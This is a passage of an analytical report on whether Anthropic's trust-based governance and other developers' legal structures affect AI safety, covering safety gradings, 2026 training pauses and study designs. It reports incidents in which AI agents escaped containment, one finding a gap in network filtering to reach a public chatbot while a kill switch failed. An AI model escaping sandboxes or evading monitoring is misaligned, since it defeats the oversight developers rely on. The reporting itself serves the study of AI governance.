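Someone must also be able to enforce the promise in court. Sharma reports that the trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the trust agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. If those shares made up half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, 10% of them would cost about $75 billion. Someone who first bought shares when they were listed could not qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google are large enough to be obvious candidates, but their Class N shares presumably don't count because they have no general vote.

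Sharma's list of those who can enforce the trustees' duty includes nobody like the attorneys general who kept OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, and Anthropic was never a charity. If the trustees neglected that duty, the others able to enforce it would be the company they oversee, its founders, or investors with tens of billions of dollars at stake.

In October, loops noticed that the charter referred to a Voting Agreement that Anthropic had not published and to which the trust was apparently a party. The agreement might contain nothing of interest, or it might commit the trust to appoint directors in a particular way.

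### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that would earn billions of dollars, but the company's tests leave it seriously uncertain whether criminals could use the model to attack a power grid. The trust's four directors want to withhold the model, while the founders want to release it.

The founders start with an advantage because one of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, helps make the first decision on whether to release a model. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers. Sharma explains that, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment and release plan are good enough. If they approve, the model goes on sale unless somebody intervenes.

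The trustees can intervene directly in one situation. Anthropic might argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. If the case for release relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust have to approve the company's Risk Report, so the trustees can stop the release by withholding approval. Managers who expected a refusal could try to avoid this rule by writing a report that rests mainly on the model's safeguards and mentions competitors only in passing. Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it goes ahead. The rule is also part of a policy that Anthropic revised repeatedly in 2026, not the charter, which is harder to change.

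If the rule does not apply, the four directors have to act through the board, where they have a four-to-three majority if all four are in office and agree. In early October 2026 only three were in office, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan remained in the trust's seats, alongside three directors elected by shareholders. The charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie, so he could have decided a three-to-three vote on whether to overrule him.

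The tie-break rule did not apply if the chief executive had a conflict of interest. Amodei's shares would gain from a successful release, but courts don't usually treat an interest that a director has in common with every other stockholder as a conflict. If the tie-break rule survived the share sale, one empty seat is enough for the trust to lose its majority.

Even when every seat is full, one of the trust's four directors could side with the founders. The trustees can't give that director orders, because directors owe their duty to the company. They can remove the director and elect somebody else, although Zinner and Sharma both mention that one of the four seats needs additional approval. If the dissenting director held that seat, the trustees might not be able to choose a replacement alone. The four trustees could also split two against two. All this takes time, and much of any damage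 a model causes will be done by the time customers have used it for a fortnight.

If all four directors vote to withhold the model, they have the stronger legal position. The founders can't use the Class F share to remove them, and can't sue them merely for sacrificing profit, which a public benefit corporation is allowed to do. If Amodei released the model anyway, the board could dismiss him. Sharma wants companies to decide in advance what the consequences of bypassing a safeguard will be, and considers it an open question how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between its managers, its board and its trust.

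The founders could then fight back by asking the employees to help them overrule the trust, or by threatening to leave and take much of the staff with them. In theory, the Class F share should deter them from leaving, because they lose it if five of the seven withdraw from their joint company. But that takes 90 days, and the revolt at OpenAI lasted five days. The four directors would have more secure legal rights than OpenAI's board had in 2023, but would face much the same practical problem. They would also be able to point to a specific danger, which OpenAI's board did not do for its staff.

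### Protection from whom?

Supporters value the arrangement mainly because it protects long-term decisions from stock market pressure, and this part of their case is fairly strong. At an ordinary company, a fund that is angry about a delayed product can campaign to replace the directors. At Anthropic, that campaign would fail unless the founders were divided, even if every other shareholder joined it. Research has found that workplace injuries rose at companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts, which gives some reason to think such protection could matter for safety.

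The market can still put pressure on the company through its share price, since a fall makes employees poorer and new capital more expensive. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. The structure also protects a founder who wants to hurry, because outside shareholders who thought Anthropic reckless would find it as hard to replace its directors as those who thought it timid.

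Special voting shares have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This suggests that investors needn't lose money by giving up control, although the founders of the most promising companies are also best placed to demand it. The figures don't measure safety, and the unusual part of Anthropic's arrangement is the trust.

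Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same is true of the founders, whom Anthropic describes in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Any board relies on character to some extent, but here fewer people can correct a bad choice. If the trustees and founders both came to care mainly about growth, no other group could outvote them, and the large investors able to enforce the trust agreement might welcome the change.

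The opposite fear is that guardians of a mission become too hard to remove. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept independent guardians of its social mission after Unilever bought it. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds in a dispute involving the brand. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, complained to Fortune (2026) that the guardians could do whatever they wanted, regardless of the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

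Fried's objection can't fully apply to Anthropic if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust. The two criticisms describe a trade-off. Letting people overrule a trust allows them to correct its mistakes, but also to remove it for doing its job, which exposes it to commercial pressure. Requiring a large majority of employees for an override is one attempt at a compromise, because they are more likely to unite against an obviously bad trust than against an inconvenient one.

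Legal scholars have focused on what would make Anthropic's commitment to its mission last. Roberto Tallarita discussed the company's filing as an experiment in corporate governance with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that the mission "needs machinery". Anthropic has built many mechanisms for choosing directors but fewer for handling disagreements between those directors and the managers.

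Some of the missing parts would be easy to add. Sharma proposes that a company specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. The finance chief would also work out before each launch how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. Anthropic has enough money to survive such a delay, so the exercise would mainly show how much its managers stood to lose by agreeing to one.

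### When nobody uses a power

An effective trust might never block anything, because managers who know that it would refuse a dangerous release will not propose one. A powerless trust would never block anything either, so it is hard to tell from the absence of disputes whether a trust is effective.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to judge whether a trust is effective from a lack of visible clashes with management. Suppose an effective trust has a 20% chance of a visible clash each year, while an ineffective one has none. The effective trust would have a 33% chance of going five years without a clash, so five quiet years would be moderate evidence that a trust is ineffective. But if an effective trust deterred managers so well that the yearly chance of a clash was only 2%, it would have a 90% chance of going five years without one, and five quiet years would barely help researchers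 distinguish it from an ineffective trust.

It is more useful to look for decisions on which the trustees and the founders disagreed. The clearest sign that the trust works would be if its directors delayed a profitable release against the chief executive's wishes and kept their seats. Other signs would be the appointment of a director whom the founders had opposed, or a Risk Report that Anthropic changed in substance after the trustees sent it back.

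The trust's public acts so far are weaker evidence. In April 2026 it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, apparently without dispute. Its trustees also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei claims significant progress towards the company's mission but adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The trustees' commentary suggests that they are paying attention, but it did not require the company to give anything up. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model did involve a sacrifice, but Dario Amodei announced it, so it is evidence of a founder's caution rather than the trust's power.

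Anthropic could provide better evidence without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many Risk Reports needed the trust's approval each year, how many the trustees questioned or refused, and how long each release waited as a result. If the trustees approved every report within a day, their approval would look like a formality. Outsiders have at least some comparable evidence about OpenAI, because Zico Kolter testified that its safety committee had twice formally asked for delays.

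Outsiders can already see vacancies on the board. Finding a good director takes time, but trustees who expected to need their majority would have had a strong reason to fill Kreps's seat quickly.

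## Do differently structured developers behave differently on safety?

A trust or a nonprofit parent could improve a company's everyday safety work without visibly overruling anyone. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI should do that work better than developers with ordinary owners. They took the top two places in two recent gradings, but the graders gave credit for governance itself, and the companies differ in many ways besides legal form.

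The gradings consist mostly of practice measures, which record what a developer does about safety, such as the tests it runs or the policies it publishes. The studies of airlines and nursing homes include outcome measures, which record harm or near-harm.

### Two gradings and what they reward

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute collected facts under 37 indicators in six domains and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

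*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses the safety frameworks of twelve companies and none of their other documents. SaferAI's researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The totals ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have received 54%.

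The last column of the table leaves out the governance dimension and averages the other three.

| Developer | Legal form | Safety index, out of 4.3 | Framework score | Framework score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefit corporation with a trust | 2.66 | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | Benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 2.28 | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | 2.01 | 20% | 23% |
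| Meta | Ordinary listed company | 1.32 | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | For-profit, now part of SpaceX | 0.65 | 16% | 16% |

The other four companies in the index are Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). If every order of the nine were equally likely, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. Their ranking is weaker evidence for mission-protecting structures than it appears, because of what the scores contain.

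One of the index's indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", rates whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Using the total score to test whether such commitments improve safety would be circular, because the commitments raise the score by definition. A rough correction is to recalculate the scores from the published letter grades without the governance domain. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind then shrinks from about 0.60 points to 0.46, and the top four stay in the same order.

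The correction is incomplete because governance also affects the grades for safety frameworks. Reviewers of those frameworks criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over deployment.

The circularity affects SaferAI's grades more. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind and Meta falls from 13 or 14 points to 6. These criteria cover risk officers, audits and board oversight rather than ownership, but anyone asking whether good governance leads to safer practice would still have to remove them from the grades first.

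The graders' information was uneven too. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for the previous edition of the index gave Google DeepMind and Meta only a line each but described Anthropic's structure as fine-tuned "for the ability to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind". The graders should have judged for themselves whether that was true.

Cooperating with the Future of Life Institute also raises a company's score. Answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the five companies that answered in 2026 received the five highest scores. They may be more careful, or they may have given the graders more to praise. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

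Some domain grades are more informative than the total. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI has a nonprofit parent and Google DeepMind has an ordinary corporate owner, yet all three received a C+ for risk assessment, the domain closest to a release decision. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests.

The domain on current harms is the closest to an outcome measure, because it includes reported incidents as well as benchmark results. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C−, and Meta got a D−. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Incident counts need to be adjusted for use, however, because a company with a billion users will have more incidents than an equally careful company with a million.

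### When a policy and a practice part

SaferAI's researchers assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or whether the company kept it. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold far too high to catch anything.

xAI shows how far a document can be from conduct. It released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's tests, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. A draft of the framework had contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained them.

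A grade can also be hard to interpret when the grader helped write the framework. The Emirati company G42 came third in SaferAI's grading with 24%, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The paper also notes that another ranking, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas its own grading puts Meta slightly ahead. Its researchers looked for explicit promises, and Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

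Changes in a safety policy are more revealing than its length, because a company that drops a promise has usually found it inconvenient. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. A structure designed to protect a company's mission should help it keep such promises under commercial pressure. Trustees might honestly believe that pausing alone would achieve nothing, but because all four companies weakened or dropped their pledges, it seems that competition affected them regardless of who controlled them.

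### Counting research papers

Published research can be measured without relying on graders' opinions of a company. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about training models with human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. None were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. The count is now mainly of historical interest, and its first version left out some papers because of a mistake in the code.

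Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. To avoid counting joint work twice, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

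Which company leads in safety research depends on the measure. Google DeepMind, a large laboratory with an ordinary corporate owner, published more safety papers than the other companies and more than any of the six universities. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusual structures, received the most citations for their safety papers.

The data also had gaps large enough to change a ranking. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers by hand from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted Meta's research. They credited all of OpenAI's generative AI research with 17,709 citations, but their data seem to omit one of its best-known papers, which has about 13,000. None of these counts includes unpublished work, and a company may keep a safety technique secret from competitors or criminals.

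Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with harms that appear after release, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. They attribute the companies' neglect of these harms partly to commercial incentives. But the universities have no products to protect and neglected them almost as much, so the profit motive can explain at most a small part of the neglect. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety in general (16%) than the universities did (12%).

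### What so few companies can show

Even perfectly accurate scores would not show whether a company's structure causes safer practice. Delaney and colleagues observe that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. As with Denmark's foundation-owned companies, cautious founders could account for both the unusual structure and the safer practice. DeepMind's founders never secured an unusual structure, yet their laboratory comes third in the index. Its score is 0.27 points below OpenAI's and 0.69 above Meta's, so it is closer to OpenAI than to Meta, the other company with ordinary owners.

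Chance is a further problem. Suppose a researcher ranks seven developers by how well their structures protect a mission, and then by how safely they behave. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With seven companies, n(n² − 1) is 336, so the formula becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/56.

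By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. For seven companies, this requires a correlation of at least about 0.79, which means that Σd² can be no more than 12. A single misplaced company can bring Σd² to that limit. If the company with the most protective structure comes fourth on safety, the next three each move up a place, and Σd² is 3² + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. If it comes fifth, Σd² is 20 and the correlation drops to 0.64, which is not significant even though the other six companies are still in the predicted order relative to each other.

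Adding Alibaba Cloud and Mistral would bring the sample to nine developers but lower the correlation needed for statistical significance only to about 0.70, and most of the nine would tie on structure. A real but moderate effect could therefore easily go undetected. Even a significant result would not rule out the founders' motives as the cause.

Outcome measures can't distinguish developers' records on catastrophes, since there are none to compare. Suppose seven developers each operate for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 35 company-years. If the chance of a catastrophe were p per company per year, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁵. The highest p still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes the chance of seeing none 5%. The rule of three approximates this p as 3 divided by the number of observations, here 3/35, or about 8.6%.

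A company with a yearly risk of 8.6% would have a 59% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, so the clean record provides little reassurance. It is even less useful for comparing structures. If two of the seven companies had mission-protecting structures, their ten company-years would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 26%, and the other 25 company-years with a risk of up to about 11%. The record couldn't show which group was safer. The calculation also treats the risk as constant, although each new generation of models may be more dangerous than the last.

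### The slowdowns of 2026

Writing policies and papers is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than stopping work on its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work on their next models in the second half of 2026, after the index had finished collecting evidence.

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

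Another escape led to the second pause. On 20 September an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of its restricted network and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, along with internal work in which those models used tools. It announced the pause on 25 September and lifted it on 1 October.

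TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed, so the escape seems to have been easier to detect than to stop. In November OpenAI said it could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The second pause lasted eleven days, and customers could use ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one. It hasn't published the cost, but the computing already used for the abandoned run may have cost more than the delay.

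The pause may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI was so short of computing that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that shortage can use idle training chips to serve paying customers. The escape explains the date of the pause better than the shortage does, but the shortage could have made the decision easier. Records of how OpenAI used the chips during those eleven days would help show whether it did.

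Anthropic had also slowed down in the summer for similar reasons. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which its models had got out of a test environment. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

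The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in full, and a commenter there adds that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

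Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. Both assessments can be correct, since a delay can make a company lose ground to its rivals without much changing when anyone builds a dangerous model.

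Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

The financial cost of the six weeks is unknown, but it can't have been large for Anthropic. Its computing for research and future models cost about $54 million a day in the first half of 2026. Leaving a fifth of that capacity idle for six weeks would have wasted about $450 million, less than 0.5% of what it expected to keep from its share sale.

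Investors did not visibly punish the decision either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The shares had been below the offer price the week before, so a one-day rise of that size is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Does legal structure explain any of it?

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's two pauses is that escapes prompted them. Each pause followed one, and Altman described the first pause as forced on the company. Nonprofit control would be part of the explanation if the Foundation's safety committee had demanded either pause. Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice asked for delays, but he did so in May, before both pauses, so his testimony can't show whether the committee demanded either one.

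Structure is more likely to have influenced Anthropic's November delay. The founders knew that shareholders couldn't replace them, so they could accept a cost to shareholders eleven days after the shares began trading. But this shows only that the structure permitted the delay. The trust isn't known to have asked for it, and an ordinary board could have justified a six-week delay to protect the company's most valuable asset from theft.

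Several other explanations fit at least as well. Anthropic had just raised a great deal of money without taking on more customers, and injuries at metal mines fell in the same situation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. In the race model, a leader with a larger advantage can take more safety precautions. Karpf concludes that companies shouldn't be left to police themselves.

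Staff also influenced both companies. OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pace. OpenAI's staff had defeated the directors who were trying to restrain their chief executive in 2023, but three years later some staff were asking for restraint. The board had changed by then, though the nonprofit still had ultimate control of the company.

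Public support for slowing down is a poor guide to what a company will do. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's first call for a slower pace in September, although Musk's AI company had just received an F in the index. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported it more cautiously. Axios described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the rest.

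Google and Meta are the natural comparison because both are conventional public companies that could afford to pause. Neither is known to have announced a similar pause in 2026. Their legal structure might be the reason, but they may also have had fewer escapes or disclosed fewer of them. The Future of Life Institute found no clear indication of who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could halt a deployment, a difference that could matter after an escape.

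## Which research methods could show cause with so few companies?

Seven companies are too few to compare, but together they make hundreds of decisions about models, revise their policies often and employ thousands of people. The most promising methods therefore compare decisions, dates or people instead of companies.

Whichever method researchers choose, they have to rule out confounders, which are factors that affect both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The most familiar one here is the founders' caution, which could lead a company both to set up a trust and to test carefully. Comparing a company with its own past largely removes this problem, as long as the same people stay in charge and remain equally cautious.

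It doesn't account for capability, which tends to change along with structure because developers raise money and reorganise to build stronger models. Suppose a developer spends four weeks testing a model for two dangerous capabilities, then sells shares and spends six weeks testing a stronger model for four dangerous capabilities. Its testing time rises by half, but the time per capability falls from two weeks to a week and a half. Researchers need to know what a model could do before they can judge whether its developer was careful.

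Developers also react to the same events. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved people or resources to safety work after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic sold shares to the public a few months later. A researcher who studied only Anthropic could credit the share sale with changes that began with the attack. A developer that heard the same news but wasn't selling shares would provide a comparison.

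### Tracing a single decision

Process tracing tests rival explanations of one decision by checking for the evidence each would have left. It needs meeting minutes, messages and drafts with reliable dates. A researcher could use it to find out whether the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee caused the company's pause in September 2026.

If the committee caused the pause, somebody must have told it about the escape before OpenAI stopped training. A log showing that its members heard only the next day would rule this explanation out, although they might still have prolonged the pause. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation must pass it to remain possible. Passing the test proves little, since OpenAI could have informed the committee and then made its own decision. A "smoking gun", such as a message in which managers proposed to carry on and the committee refused,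 would be much stronger evidence, but its absence would not rule the explanation out.

Suppose a researcher initially gives the committee explanation a 20% chance, and estimates that such a message would turn up 30% of the time if the committee caused the pause and 2% of the time if it didn't. Finding the message multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.02, or 15, and raises the probability from 20% to 79%. If a thorough search turns up no message, the probability falls only to 15%.

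The method can establish why one decision had the outcome it did, but not how often similar decisions have that outcome. It also fails if the company chooses which documents to hand over, or if people who expect a lawsuit stop writing things down. Lawsuits are nevertheless the best public source. Without Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, outsiders would not have Zico Kolter's sworn account of the delays his committee requested. A researcher should also trace some uneventful releases, because dramatic decisions may reveal little about ordinary ones.

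### Before and after a change in funding or control

A funding round, share sale or reorganisation has a date, so researchers can compare a developer's behaviour before and after it. They might measure the change in how long the developer's models spent in testing, then subtract the change at developers that had no such event, as the studies of nuclear plants did. But those studies had 48 reactors that changed owners, whereas a share sale usually affects only one developer.

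Researchers can judge the result by pretending that each of the other developers had sold shares on the same day and calculating the change for each. If the sale had no effect, the real seller would still have a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of showing the largest fall in testing time among seven developers. Even the most extreme result would therefore miss the usual 5% standard. If a second developer later sold shares and also showed the largest fall among seven, the chance of both results would be 1 in 49, or about 2%. Combining several events therefore helps if they are similar and independent.

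Companies also choose when to raise money, and their managers know long beforehand. OpenAI proposed a reorganisation in December 2024 and completed a different one in October 2025, and its behaviour could have changed at any point in between. Dates chosen without regard to a model's test results are more useful because they come closer to a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control changes one factor for some organisations and not for others. For example, newly listed companies commonly bar staff from selling shares for a fixed period, often about six months. Researchers could compare testing times before and after the bar lifts.

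The end of a financial quarter is another such date. If a listed developer's releases were spread evenly over each 13-week quarter, about three out of 20 would come in the final two weeks. Seven or more would fall there by chance only 2.5% of the time. A researcher who found such a cluster would then check whether it existed before the company was listed, and whether the models in it had been tested for less time. Release dates are public, but the dates testing began mostly aren't.

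### A study of revised safety frameworks

Developers publish safety frameworks and revise them fairly often, so the frameworks offer more cases than share sales do. Barkett and colleagues propose coding the direction of each revision and comparing its date with the dates of nearby events. Revisions should follow new safety findings if developers are learning, and competition if they are drifting, meaning that they gradually accept departures from their own standards.

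Zhu (2026) did much of the groundwork in *Silent Revision*, collecting 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and coding 710 commitments across twelve revisions. When developers changed the substance of an existing commitment, they weakened it, dropped it or moved it elsewhere 75% of the time. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became looser overall. If each new commitment counted as a stricter change, stricter changes would slightly outnumber looser ones.

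The direction of a revision alone couldn't show what caused it. Meta's framework used to rule out releasing a model that crossed its "high" risk threshold, and now allows the release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta may have made this change because it learned that safeguards work, or because it disliked falling behind its rivals. Checking whether a rival's release or a safety finding came shortly before the revision could help to separate these explanations, but Zhu did not compare revisions with either.

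**Coding the revisions.** An assistant removes company names, dates and version numbers from each pair of versions and shuffles their order. Two coders then mark every changed commitment as stricter or looser without knowing which text is newer. A revision counts as looser if at least 60% of its changes are looser, as stricter if at least 60% are stricter, and otherwise as neutral. The coders have to compare the full texts because developers' own summaries omit many changes. By Zhu's more demanding standard, the summaries failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Meta also kept the same version number when it replaced one text with another that covered fewer models.

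The coders need a rule for new commitments before they start. If the 60% rule ignores new commitments, it classes nine of Zhu's twelve revisions as looser, two as stricter and one as neutral. If it counts every new commitment as stricter, the result is three looser, three stricter and six neutral. A sensible compromise would be to count a new commitment as stricter only if outsiders could tell that the company had broken it. Coders could also borrow a distinction from *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), which separates a framework's demands from its requests and encouragement.

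**Agreement between coders.** Krippendorff's alpha measures how far coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. If two coders disagree on 15% of revisions and chance would make them disagree on 60%, alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 0.75. The conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667, and the study should aim for 0.8. If the coders fall below the minimum, the researchers should rewrite the instructions and start again with new coders. Zhu's coders reached about 0.9 on the direction of change, but apart from Zhu they were all language models, so the new study should use people.

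A separate team, which hasn't seen the coding, lists the events with their dates. For competition, it should list only the occasions when a rival overtook the developer's best model on a public index chosen in advance. Listing every rival release would make nearly every revision appear to follow competition, because if rivals release models at random about once a month, 95% of 90-day periods contain at least one release. A safety finding should be a published incident or test result about a danger that the revised passage covers. The main window is the 90 days before each revision, and the researchers repeat the analysis with 30 and 180 days to see whether the result depends on that choice.

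The revisions in this table are invented.

| Revision | Direction | Relevant safety finding in previous 90 days | Overtaken by a rival in previous 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, first | Stricter | Yes | No |
| Developer A, second | Looser | No | Yes |
| Developer A, third | Looser | No | Yes |
| Developer B, first | Stricter | Yes | No |
| Developer B, second | Looser | Yes | Yes |
| Developer B, third | Neutral | No | No |
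| Developer C, first | Looser | No | Yes |
| Developer C, second | Looser | No | No |

All four revisions that came after a rival had overtaken the developer were looser. If four revisions were picked at random from the eight, five of which were looser, all four would be looser 7% of the time (5 of 70 possible selections). Developer B's second revision followed both kinds of event, so it can't help distinguish between the hypotheses. Excluding it raises the figure to 11%, so the pattern is weak evidence even though it may look obvious in a small table.

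**What would refute each hypothesis.** Zhu lists 19 revisions with their own version labels, from seven developers. Suppose that 12 of them are looser, and that 40% of randomly chosen dates fall shortly after a rival overtook the developer. The researchers could decide in advance that drift is worth worrying about only if it would lead at least 70% of looser revisions to fall shortly after such an event. If five or fewer of the 12 did, drift of that strength would be refuted, because it would produce a number that low less than 4% of the time. Nine or more would support drift, since chance would produce that many only 1.5% of the time. Six to eight would be inconclusive.

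The same standard can apply to the learning hypothesis. If learning implies that at least 70% of all revisions follow a relevant safety finding, the hypothesis would be refuted if nine or fewer of the 19 did. Both the learning and competition hypotheses could fail. For example, xAI published a new version of its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before a Californian law began requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. That deadline may explain the date better than either learning or competition.

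Anthropic made eight of the 19 revisions, so the researchers should check whether the result holds without them. Unpublished findings are a more serious problem, because a revision prompted by one could look like a response to a rival. OpenAI, for example, did not make most of its losses of control over agents public. A rival's powerful new model can also be both a competitive threat and a safety finding. Even a clear result would concern what developers promise, which may differ from what they do.

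### Surveys, interviews and observation

Safety climate is staff's shared impression of how much their organisation values safety in practice. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, asking, for example, whether people feel able to delay a project. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look beyond whether a company has safety policies and assess whether its culture leads it to search for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

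*When technology is not enough* (2025) offers a small model for such work. It describes an anonymous survey of cybersecurity culture at a safety-critical industrial company, with 62 respondents, followed by voluntary interviews. The researchers kept the questionnaire short so that more people would answer, and promised not to use the answers to evaluate anyone's unit. The same promise would matter at an AI developer whose whole safety team is a few named people.

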